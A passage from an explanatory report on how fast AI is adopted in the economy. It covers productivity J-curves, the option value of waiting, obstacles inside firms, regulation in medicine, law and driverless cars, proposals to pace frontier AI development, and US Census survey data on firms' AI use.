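| Year | Employees serving customers | Sales | Measured output per employee | Output per employee, counting the new procedures at cost |
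|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $10 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 90 | $9 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 90 | $9 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | 100 | $11.5 million | $115,000 | $115,000 |

The firm is building something all along, and it ends up 15% better than it started. An outsider who sees only the sales figures would conclude that it got 10% worse and then suddenly 28% better. The firm recovers its $2 million of lost sales about four months into the fourth year.

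The hidden investment can be large. *The AI Transformation Gap Index* cites an estimate by Brynjolfsson and his co-authors that counting this investment would put total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) 15.9% above the official figure by 2017.

The dip can also be real, since people make mistakes with new tools and production stops while someone fixes them. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) reports that Kristina McElheran and colleagues found American manufacturers using industrial AI often ran into short-term bottlenecks because the new tools didn't fit established ways of working. Productivity moved from losses to gains as the firms invested in data systems, retraining and redesigned processes. Census Bureau data show the same early disruption and later improvement for most firms, though not all, according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026).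 This is the most direct evidence that the J-curve applies to AI, but it comes from early industrial systems, where a fault can halt a production line. The dip may therefore be shallower for an office that adopts a chatbot.

Large companies in other industries show a similar but weaker pattern. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score how deeply 510 American companies used AI, based on their annual reports from 2016 to 2025. Outside the technology sector, companies at the pilot stage had profit margins 2.7 percentage points lower than companies with no AI use, after adjusting for lasting differences between firms and for the year. Companies with AI in their core business had margins 12.6 points higher.

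The upper end of that curve is based on only 19 companies outside technology, and successful firms may have more money to spend on AI. When Yu and colleagues compared companies within the same sector and year, the early dip shrank to 1.7 points, too small to distinguish from chance. They also found no link between AI use and revenue per employee, a measure closer than profit to what the J-curve describes.

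A firm that is wasting its money goes through the same early dip as one that is investing it well, so the J-curve is a risky way to explain a disappointing year. Anyone who offers that explanation should be able to name what the firm has built and say when the gains should appear.

### When it makes sense to wait

Even a manager who is sure that AI will pay off may have good reason not to install it yet. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, published in September, models the decision as a real option, which is the right to make an investment later without having to. A firm has three choices:

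- It can deploy AI now, paying the full cost and earning money immediately.
- It can run a pilot, which costs less and earns nothing yet, but teaches the firm how to use AI.
- It can wait, which costs nothing and teaches it nothing.

In the second period the firm sees how good AI has become. If it ran a pilot or waited, it now deploys only if that looks profitable. If it deployed at the start, it gets only a fraction of the improvement, because it built its system around an older model. Tewari calls this fraction ρ. It is near 1 if the firm can easily swap in a new model and near 0 if the firm would have to rebuild the system.

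The table gives Tewari's results for invented but consistent numbers. Today's AI has a level of 1, and a full deployment costs 2.

| Expected level of AI next period | ρ | Value of deploying now | Value of a pilot | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.8 | **0.054** | −0.103 | 0.000 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.098 | **0.117** | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | **0.358** | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | **0.726** | 0.160 |
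| 2.4 | 0.9 | **0.947** | 0.726 | 0.160 |

For a system that is hard to upgrade (ρ = 0.2), raising the expected level from 1.8 to 2.4 adds 0.11 to the value of deploying now, 0.15 to the value of waiting and 0.61 to the value of a pilot. Faster progress therefore makes AI worth more to the firm, but makes deploying today's system less attractive relative to waiting or running a pilot. With these numbers, progress raises the value of waiting more than the value of deploying now whenever the chance that AI will be profitable next period is more than 1.25 times ρ, which is 25% for this system.

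Uncertainty about how much AI will improve also gives firms a reason to wait. A firm that waits can deploy if AI improves enormously and decide not to if it hardly improves, while a firm that has already deployed is exposed to both outcomes. A wider range of possible outcomes with the same average therefore makes waiting more valuable but doesn't benefit a firm that has already deployed.

Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI, and the model leaves out a good deal. It has only two periods and no competitors, although a rival that deploys first might take the customers. In every row of the table, a pilot or immediate deployment does better than simply waiting. The case for delay is weak for a subscription that a firm can cancel next month, because little of the cost is irreversible. It is much stronger for a bank that would have to rebuild its lending system around a particular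 AI model.

### Obstacles inside the firm

A pilot helps only if the firm can act on what it learns. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) lists six obstacles that stall company projects: data, access rights, security, governance, changes to people's work, and cost. Costa helps companies install AI at the technology services firm HCLTech, so he sees many of these failures but has an interest in describing them as problems that services can fix. The surveys he uses are mostly from 2024 and 2025.

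Poor data often results from unclear ownership. Sales, billing and customer service may each keep their own record of the same customer, and no one department has the authority to decide which is right. Access is also a problem. Costa cites a finding that most corporate connections to generative AI bypassed single sign-on, the system a company uses to check who an employee is and what they may open.

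Responsibility is harder to settle because it means deciding in advance who will be blamed for mistakes. Before a system goes live, the organisation has to assign someone to monitor it, keep records of what it did, and decide when a person should take over. Costa reports that only a minority of organisations have such arrangements company-wide. If the operations department expects to be blamed for the mistakes while another department gets credit for the savings, it has good reason to ask for another pilot.

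Skills and resistance are closely connected. Untrained staff get poor results and conclude that the tool is useless. Experienced employees may also suspect, sometimes correctly, that writing down what they know will make them easier to replace. Makridis (2025), as summarised by Yu and colleagues, found that employees who understood their organisation's plan for AI were more likely to use it often. This is consistent with uncertainty increasing resistance, although people who already use AI may simply pay more attention to the plan.

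Electric utilities dealt with the shortage of skills by supplying the skills themselves. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free, because it would make its money selling electricity. AI companies have a similar incentive to send engineers to their customers.

MIT's Project NANDA reported in 2025 that about 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit, which has become the most widely quoted figure on failed projects. Some of those pilots may still have been useful, since a pilot can save time without a measurable effect on profit. Costa attributes the figure to projects dropping out at each of six stages. If 60% of projects passed each stage, fewer than 5% would pass all six. But many other combinations of pass rates would give the same total, so we can't tell from this calculation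 which obstacle matters most.

### Are managers simply slow?

A blunter explanation is that managers dislike change and use the obstacles as excuses. The history of electrification partly supports this. An engineer at General Electric still recommended shared motors for many uses in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine ran its machines from a line shaft until 1962.

But the delay depended heavily on what electrification cost each factory, which suggests that slow or stubborn managers weren't the main cause. Utilities found it easier to sell power to firms that were putting up new buildings than to firms with their own generators. Growing industries such as tobacco and transport equipment built the best electric factories first, according to the summary of David's paper. Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) examines records of individual manufacturers in North Carolina from 1905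 to 1926. It concludes that established manufacturers had invested in older technology, which kept them from taking full advantage of electricity, and that others depended on the power grid and on access to finance. As these constraints eased, more manufacturers electrified.

The evidence for AI is less clear. Yu and colleagues found in 2025 that 70% of large software and services companies had built AI deeply into their business. No large bank had, though about 85% were at the pilot stage. The gap could reflect rational caution, since banks have older systems and more to lose from a mistake, or it could reflect timid managers. The "pilot" label can also include companies that already use AI in their operations. The payments company Fiserv was using it in customer service and fraud prevention in 2024, but was scored as a pilot because its report didn't emphasise the financial results.

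Economists have long found that management quality explains much of the difference in productivity between firms. It explains well why one bank is years behind another with the same systems and regulator, but it is a poor explanation for why nearly all banks stop at the same stage.

The two explanations also imply different forecasts. If managers are slow by temperament, AI should spread gradually, as they retire or competitors overtake them. If they are waiting for a system worth committing to, many could move at once when upgrades become easier or the risks become clearer. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a similar result in a model that Yu and colleagues cite. When a new technology might cause serious harm, gradual adoption lets society learn about the danger first, and adoption speeds up as time passes without a disaster. American manufacturing changed in a burst of this kind. After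 three decades of growing by less than 1% a year, output relative to labour and capital combined grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

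## How do law, liability and professional rules set the pace?

A manager who has decided to adopt AI may still need other people's permission. Before a hospital can let software read scans alone, a regulator has to allow it, an insurer has to cover it and someone has to pay for it. These requirements exist largely because bad decisions often hurt people other than those who made them.

### What a good product still needs

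In many fields a product needs approval before anyone may use it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats most software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device and sorts devices into three classes by risk. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that most AI devices fall in the middle class. Their makers usually have to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Approval protects patients, who can't test a device themselves, but it causes delay because the maker has to collect evidence and wait for the agency to review it. A developer that retrains its model may also have to apply again.

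FDA review is fairly short. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps with applications, reports a median of about 170 days for the traditional route. Two devices with no equivalent on the market took 328 and 485 days. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, AI time horizons double about one and a half times in 170 days. Approved products will therefore tend to lag behind the newest models, but the review is too short to explain a ten-year delay.

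Licences reserve certain tasks for people who have passed an examination and can lose the right to practise. They protect clients who can't tell good advice from bad, but they can also prevent a company from selling competent advice that no licensed person has given.

Liability encourages caution even without a regulator, because a hospital may have to pay for its mistakes. Software poses a particular problem for insurers because one fault can cause claims at many hospitals at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. If their mistakes are unrelated, the total will be close to $10 million in most years and almost never above $20 million. If they all use the same software and it has a 1% chance of failing everywhere at once, the average is the same, but the insurer could face a bill for $1 billion. Malpractice policies now often cover only diagnoses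 that a licensed physician has reviewed, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. For a hospital that can't afford to go uninsured, this has much the same effect as a ban on letting software diagnose patients without a physician's review.

Procurement rules require a public body to publish its requirements, invite bids and score them, which protects taxpayers from waste and favouritism. If 18 months pass between the first draft of the requirements and the signed contract, time horizons would double five times in that period at METR's recent pace. Public institutions can also fail to modernise for much longer. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

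People want a person to be accountable for a decision, someone who can explain it and lose their job over it. This gives an injured person someone to hold responsible, but the work can go no faster than someone can check it. If a doctor needs four minutes to check each scan, they can sign only 15 reports an hour, even if the software reads each scan in a second.

### Radiology since Hinton's forecast

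In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said "people should stop training radiologists now". Radiology looked easy to automate because the images were already digital and much of the work was recognising patterns. A year later, the AI model CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By September 2026 the FDA's list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

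Demand for radiologists grew anyway. American programmes offered 1,478 training places in 2026, 5% more than the year before, though fewer people applied (Radiology Business, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, puts average pay in 2025 at $571,000, while Mousa puts it at $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third over that decade, so the real increase was modest. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists, but they operate the scanners, and Hinton's forecast was about the doctors who read the images.

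Law is only part of the explanation. Mousa reports that a model's accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital it wasn't trained on. Radiologists also do other work besides reading scans, which took up only 36% of staff radiologists' time in a 2012 study at three hospitals. Even if software read every scan instantly, each radiologist could handle only about 1.6 times as much work. Software could take over more of the work of radiologists who read scans from home all day.

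Doctors also order more scans when scans become cheaper. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans. No radiologists lost their jobs. In the United States, imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, as hospitals went digital.

The law matters most for software that works without a doctor. The FDA requires such a product to recognise and reject any scan it can't read reliably. IDx-DR, which checks for eye damage caused by diabetes, is one of the few to qualify. It may examine only adults who haven't already been diagnosed with this damage, and it must refer the patient to a specialist if the photographs are poor. Its maker promises to reimburse clinics for damage caused by its errors if they follow the instructions, which solves the insurance problem for this one narrow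 task.

In April 2026 the FDA refused a request from the developer Harrison.ai to exempt several kinds of radiology software from review. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* quotes the agency's reply that one clearance doesn't prove a company can build the next device well. The agency also cited the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring devices after sale, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review.

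Some hospital leaders think the rules are now the main obstacle. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" immediately. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* replies that this would shift the risk to patients. Katz's claim is most plausible for screening mammograms, where doctors answer the same narrow question about many similar images. Even there, changing the rules wouldn't settle who pays when the software misses a cancer.

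### A better diagnosis that nobody can bill for

The gap between capability and permission is wider in general diagnosis. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* comparing its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives these results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
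|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% (with reference materials) |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The second row matters more for everyday medicine. But a simulated patient can't leave out a symptom out of embarrassment or be harmed by an unnecessary test, so the study doesn't show how much real patients would benefit.

American law treats the same system differently depending on who uses it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, software that advises a health professional may fall outside FDA review if the professional can independently check the reasons for its advice, but software that diagnoses the patient directly generally counts as a device. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no FDA-authorised device based on generative AI. In March, the FDA had given "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review,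 to a patient-facing application from RecovryAI.

A system like Microsoft's can therefore enter clinics most easily as an adviser to doctors. Clinics also have a financial reason to use it this way, because American insurers mostly pay for a clinician's visit or a listed procedure. A clinic earns more if AI lets its doctors see more patients, but it loses the fee if AI makes the visit unnecessary.

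Keeping a doctor in charge doesn't always make the result safer. If a system is right 80% of the time and doctors 47%, letting doctors replace a random fifth of its answers with their own would lower accuracy to about 73%. Doctors would do better if they could recognise the system's mistakes, but people also tend to trust computers too much. Mousa describes a 2004 trial in which specialists using computer prompts found barely half of the breast cancers in a set of images, while a second group working without prompts found 68%.

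### Driverless cars, city by city

Driverless cars have a long record of missed dates. In 2012 Google's Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla launched its first robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with a small fleet and an employee in each car. Waymo, which began as Google's project, opened its service to the general public in its first six cities on these dates:

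| City | Open to the public |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | October 2020 |
| San Francisco | June 2024 |
| Los Angeles | November 2024 |
| Austin | March 2025 |
| Atlanta | June 2025 |
| Miami | January 2026 |

Brin's forecast was about three years too early for Phoenix and seven for San Francisco. Musk's forecast was wrong by far more, since even Waymo had only a few thousand cars at the end of 2025.

Regulation explains less of this delay than one might expect. California required permits from two agencies, one for putting the cars on the road and one for charging passengers. Arizona and Texas required much less. If permits had been the main obstacle, Austin should have had a service years before San Francisco, but its service opened nine months after San Francisco's. Waymo also had to test its cars in each city and decide where to send a limited fleet. The gaps between openings have since shrunk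 from years to months, which suggests that much of the early work didn't have to be repeated in every city.

Regulators had more influence after something went wrong. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car run by Cruise, Waymo's main rival, and the Cruise car dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The suspension left the public with one fewer competitor but didn't stop the technology, since Waymo continued to expand.

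### Why cheaper drafting needn't mean cheaper law

Lawyers' work consists largely of text, which language models produce cheaply. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) argues that clients may still pay as much as before for the result they want. It identifies three bottlenecks: professional rules, the contest between opposing sides, and the time of human judges and clients.

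Professional rules do the most obvious harm in debt collection. More than 70% of Americans sued over a debt lose because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit. New York offers a tick-box form for responding, but defendants have to decide whether to invoke "laches", an obscure doctrine about unreasonable delay. The non-profit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with the form, then had to go to court over whether this counted as practising law without a licence. It won the first ruling but lost its protection on appeal. A company that offered the same help through a chatbot would face similar uncertainty, and in some states unlicensed practice is a felony.

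The second bottleneck would remain even if anyone could give legal advice. A client pays to beat or settle with an opponent, and the opponent can use AI too. A simple model of contests by the economist Gordon Tullock shows why the bill may not fall. Suppose two sides are fighting over a sum V, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the legal work done. If one side does x units of work, the other does y, and each unit costs c, the first side chooses x to maximise:

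V · x/(x + y) − c · x

When both sides face the same cost per unit of work, c, each does V/(4c) units and spends c × V/(4c), or V/4, so the unit cost cancels out. In a dispute over $1 million, each side spends $250,000 whether drafting is expensive or cheap. If the cost of drafting halves, each side does twice as much of it and still has a 50% chance of winning.

Real disputes don't follow the formula exactly, but the history of discovery, in which each side has to hand over relevant documents, is consistent with it. Computers made documents much easier to search but also multiplied them, and lawyers could wear down opponents by requesting too many or by handing over large numbers of irrelevant ones. Among the 200 largest American companies, average annual spending on large cases rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl et al. acknowledge that this doesn't prove digitisation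 caused the increase.

The same model gives a more hopeful result when the two sides start with unequal costs. If legal work costs a debtor four times as much per unit as it costs the collector, the debtor wins 20% of the time. If AI brings the debtor's cost down to the collector's, the debtor's chance of winning rises to 50%. Cheap drafting could therefore help people who have no lawyer much more than it helps two large companies suing each other. It could also lower costs where there is no opponent, as in writing a will, or where a court limits the length of filings.

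Judges are the third bottleneck. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel roughly estimates that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. He calculates that moving all public spending on civil legal aid, about $2.7 billion, to the federal courts would raise their capacity by at most 30%. Courts could use AI to work faster, and an early report from Brazil suggests that this helps. Curl and his co-authors don't want AI to replace judges, though they recognise that this is partly a value judgement. They suggest letting people choose AI arbitration if they prefer a quick answer to waiting years for a judge.

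### Can AI shorten a clinical trial?

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan uses the length of drug trials to question the idea that a superintelligence would quickly cure cancer. Trials take so long partly for statistical reasons. A trial that tests whether a drug prevents heart attacks has to continue until enough patients have had one. With the usual standards of evidence (a 5% chance of a false positive and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect), the number needed is roughly:

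42 / (ln h)²

Here h is the rate of heart attacks with the drug divided by the rate without it. A trial of a drug that cuts the rate by a fifth (h = 0.8) needs about 840 heart attacks. With 10,000 people, half of them on the drug and the others at a 2% yearly risk, that many heart attacks take between four and five years to occur, and faster computers don't make them happen sooner.

But a better drug would shorten the trial. If it halved the rate, about 90 heart attacks would be enough, and the same trial could produce results in seven months. The Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine trial began in July 2020 and had results in November, partly because the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases and infections were common. AI could also help researchers recruit patients at higher risk, which brings results sooner, and drop weak drug candidates before testing them on people.

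These gains have limits. A trial that lasts seven months can't detect a side effect that takes three years to appear. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI doubled the success rate, companies would need five candidates for each approved drug instead of ten. They could bring out more drugs for the same money, but each would still take as long as before.

The most ambitious proposal is to let an AI prediction replace part of a clinical trial. Regulators already accept some substitute measures, such as tumour shrinkage in place of longer survival. To trust a new substitute, they need evidence that it predicts what eventually happens to patients, and much of that evidence has to come from long trials. AI could therefore shorten later trials considerably, but the first ones much less.

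### When institutions speed adoption up

In 2001 Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, began paying for software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Radiologists received $7 more for each screening mammogram if they used it. Payment from this large buyer made the software routine within a decade, and by 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of American mammograms.

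A study of 43 clinics found that those using the software performed 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer, and Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018. Promising controlled trials, FDA approval in 1998 and Medicare payment had not guaranteed a benefit. A faster decision about MAI-DxO would carry the same risk unless someone measured what happened to patients afterwards.

Clearer standards can save time without lowering safety requirements. The FDA now lets a developer describe in advance how it will change a device and how it will test each change. Once the agency accepts this plan, the developer can make those updates without applying again. Innolitics also found that the "Special" route, which is mainly for changes to a maker's own device, took a median of only 29 days.

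Competition can help too, as two American states showed when they relaxed their rules on legal services. Arizona allowed people who aren't lawyers to own law firms, and the number of authorised businesses grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah let businesses apply for exemptions from its rules on ownership and unlicensed practice. Its regulator received only 20 complaints, but lawyers and business groups lobbied against the scheme and the state's supreme court tightened the entry requirements. The number of authorised businesses in Utah fell from 39 to 11 between 2022 and 2025. Both states had access to the same technology, so the rules probably account for most of the difference. The figures don't show whether clients in Arizona paid less.

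### Slowing development instead of use

None of these rules stops an AI company from training a stronger model or using it for its own research. Someone worried about recursive self-improvement therefore needs rules that apply before a product has customers.

Proposals to regulate AI development multiplied in 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists the bills then before Congress. The Frontier Act would require audits that depend on a company's revenue and resources, and let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". Another bill would make developers keep a way to shut their systems down. In a letter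 that month, the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the companies to negotiate a common pace themselves and let outsiders verify it, since AI might advance faster than governments could act.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposed five principles for a law:

- Companies would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
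- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees.
- A much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before helping to improve its successors.
- Authorities could block training or release if capabilities passed certain limits without matching progress in safety.

Of the five, the waiting period bears most directly on self-improvement. Suppose a new model would make research k times faster than the old one. During a wait of W days, the company can continue with the old model, so it loses W(1 − 1/k) days of progress at the new speed. With a 90-day wait, it loses 15 days if the new model is 1.2 times as fast and 81 if it is ten times as fast. The rule would therefore be mild in normal times and strict during an intelligence explosion, when a delay would be most useful.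 But it would still allow four to six generations of models a year, each helping to build the next, and that may be too many for safety researchers to understand. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* reports that an authority could extend the wait, which is important for this reason. A company could also try to avoid the rule by dividing one large improvement into several small ones.

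On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before passing each limit. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that the companies had also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but Congress had passed no new law.

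*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's plan met a cool reception outside Anthropic. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies could afford the rules and small ones couldn't. Vice President JD Vance had already said in September that the companies' pleas for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. The objection is strong against any rule with a high fixed cost, but weaker against a rule that applies only to the strongest models or depends on revenue, as the Frontier Act's audits would. Exempting small developers also carries a risk, however, because anyone who downloads a capable model can remove its safeguards.

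Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes a sharper objection Sacks had made in September. He argued that if Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field and fear what they are building, they can slow down, and that the prospect of lawsuits already gives them a reason to. At the time, no company had named a model it would delay. Anthropic has since postponed the start of training for its next leading model from November to January and plans to try a 14-day waiting period of its own, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

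That partly confirms Sacks's point, since Anthropic needed nobody's permission. But 14 days is far less than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone, probably because a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals. The companies might solve that by agreeing to hold back their products together, but they would risk breaking competition law. Liability is also a weak deterrent for the worst outcomes, because no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. Sacks also accused the companies of wanting regulatory approval to replace product liability, but under Amodei's November plan they would remain liable even if they followed every rule.

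Others think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that safety experts object that the plan wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligence. Amodei rejects even a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants tighter controls on chip exports to China so that American companies can slow down without falling behind. Sacks doubts that China would join a global agreement. Without one, the time American companies have for caution depends on how far ahead they are.

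Slower development would do little to delay the use of existing AI. If companies postponed every new model by a year, hospitals could still spend that year testing and installing current ones, and buyers waiting for the next model would have less reason to wait.

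## How widely is AI used, and what has it changed so far?

The best record of how many firms use AI comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks the Bureau sends a questionnaire to 200,000 businesses from a sample of 1.2 million, and about 20,000 reply. The share of firms that said they had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 24.6% in early October 2026. But the Bureau changed its question in between, so use has grown by less than the difference between those figures.

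### A question that changed twice

Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began to ask about use "in any of its business functions". A bakery that got a chatbot to write its advertisements should have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Figures from Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, from the Economic Innovation Group and from the Bureau itself give this series:

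| Replies collected | Question | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | about 10% |
| November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| Up to 3 May 2026 | Any business function | 19.8% |
| 5–18 October 2026 | Any business function | 24.6% |
| 19 October–1 November 2026 | Any business function, with AI renamed | 24.2% |

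The jump from 10% to 17.3% in two months came almost entirely from the new wording. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* had argued that the old question missed finance, sales and customer service, where firms use AI heavily. The sector figures fit that argument. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculated for the Federal Reserve that reported use under the new question rose by 159% in manufacturing, against 47% in professional services. A factory is more likely to use AI in its offices than on its production line, whereas office work is what a consultancy sells. The last surveys under the old wording had also recorded a dip among large firms, which prompted claims of a stall, such as Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*.

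The second change was political. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and defined the new term as covering the same technologies, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. From 19 October the Bureau therefore asked firms whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", explaining in brackets that this was formerly called AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reproduces both versions of the question. The new version also replaces examples such as machine learning and voice recognition with everyday uses such as marketing, coding and pricing, which might remind some firms that they use the technology.

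In the first survey with the new name, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The share answering yes fell by 0.4 points and the share answering no by 3.9. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so the drop in yes answers doesn't show a retreat from AI. The data can't prove that the new name confused people, but such a large jump in "do not know" answers in two weeks is hard to explain otherwise.

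Larger firms generally use AI more, but the smallest firms are an exception. In Willison's averages of the six surveys up to early October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine and 23.3% of those with fewer than five. Use varies just as widely between industries. In May, 39.7% of firms in the information sector and about 14% of retailers used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

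### If the curve continued

The figures for November 2025 and early October 2026 come from the same question, so we can run a logistic curve through them. Assume for the moment that every firm will eventually use AI. On such a curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows at a constant rate. The ratio was 0.209 in November (17.3 to 82.7) and 0.326 in October (24.6 to 75.4), 0.88 years later. The growth rate is therefore:

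k = ln(0.326 / 0.209) / 0.88 ≈ 0.5 a year

At this rate, half of all firms would use AI (a ratio of 1) around the end of 2028, and 90% (a ratio of 9) in 2033. The two years of replies to the old question give almost the same rate, 0.53, so the change in wording seems to have affected the level of the series much more than how fast it rises.

This is an illustration, not a forecast, mainly because nobody knows the ceiling. The same two points fit lower ceilings perfectly well:

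| Assumed ceiling | October 2027 | October 2030 | Half of all firms use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35% | 71% | End of 2028 |
| 75% | 34% | 61% | Spring 2029 |
| 50% | 33% | 47% | Never |

Two points are also too few to check the curve's fit. Growth sped up during the year, from about 0.39 a year between November and May to about 0.61 between May and October. The halfway date moves to August 2029 if the slower rate continues, or to August 2028 if the faster one does.

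Even in a correct projection, a shop whose owner used a chatbot to edit one email would count the same as an insurer that runs every claim through an AI system.

### What firms do with it

Between November 2025 and early 2026 the Census Bureau added more detailed questions, covering 15 business functions from finance to research. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three functions or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52% of users), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Individual workers' use was similarly narrow. In 65% of firms where staff used AI for work, they used it for no more than three kinds of task. Writing or editing was by far the most common. Tabarrok reports that among firms using generative AI, 85% named documents and email as a main use,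 half named searching for information and 13% named coding.

When the Bureau asked what firms had changed in order to use AI, 64% of adopters said they had changed nothing. About 15% had trained staff, another 15% had built new workflows, and just over 1% had hired someone with AI skills. Most adopters thus resemble the early factory owners who bought an electric motor but kept the old shafts and belts.

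The Bureau also asked how AI had affected total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of respondents reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Two years earlier, the figures were 94.6%, 2.8% and 2.6%. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable because the broader question brought in many light users, but neither shows any sign of large job losses.

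About a tenth of the firms using AI said it had taken over work that an employee used to do. Within that tenth, the share saying AI had taken over "a large number" of tasks tripled in two years, from 2.4% to 7.1%. Even after that growth, firms reporting this make up only roughly one in a thousand American firms.

Bonney and colleagues also found that firms reported job cuts more often when they used AI in many functions and had spent money on changing their operations. Once the economists controlled for those two factors, staff using AI for their own tasks made no significant difference. Firms with broader use were also doing better commercially. The survey can't separate cause from effect, because a thriving firm has more money to spend on AI, and a firm that wants to shrink may buy AI to help it do so. But the pattern is what one would expect if a firm has to be redesigned before it needs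 fewer people.

### Why other surveys find so many more users

At the end of 2025, the Census figure for American adoption was 18%, but figures from other surveys were as high as 78%. Allen compares three of them. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) adds figures from the consultancy McKinsey and from Ramp, which handles other firms' spending. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a survey by Goldman Sachs.

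| Who was counted | When | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms of all sizes (Census Bureau) | December 2025 | AI in any function in the last two weeks | 18% of firms |
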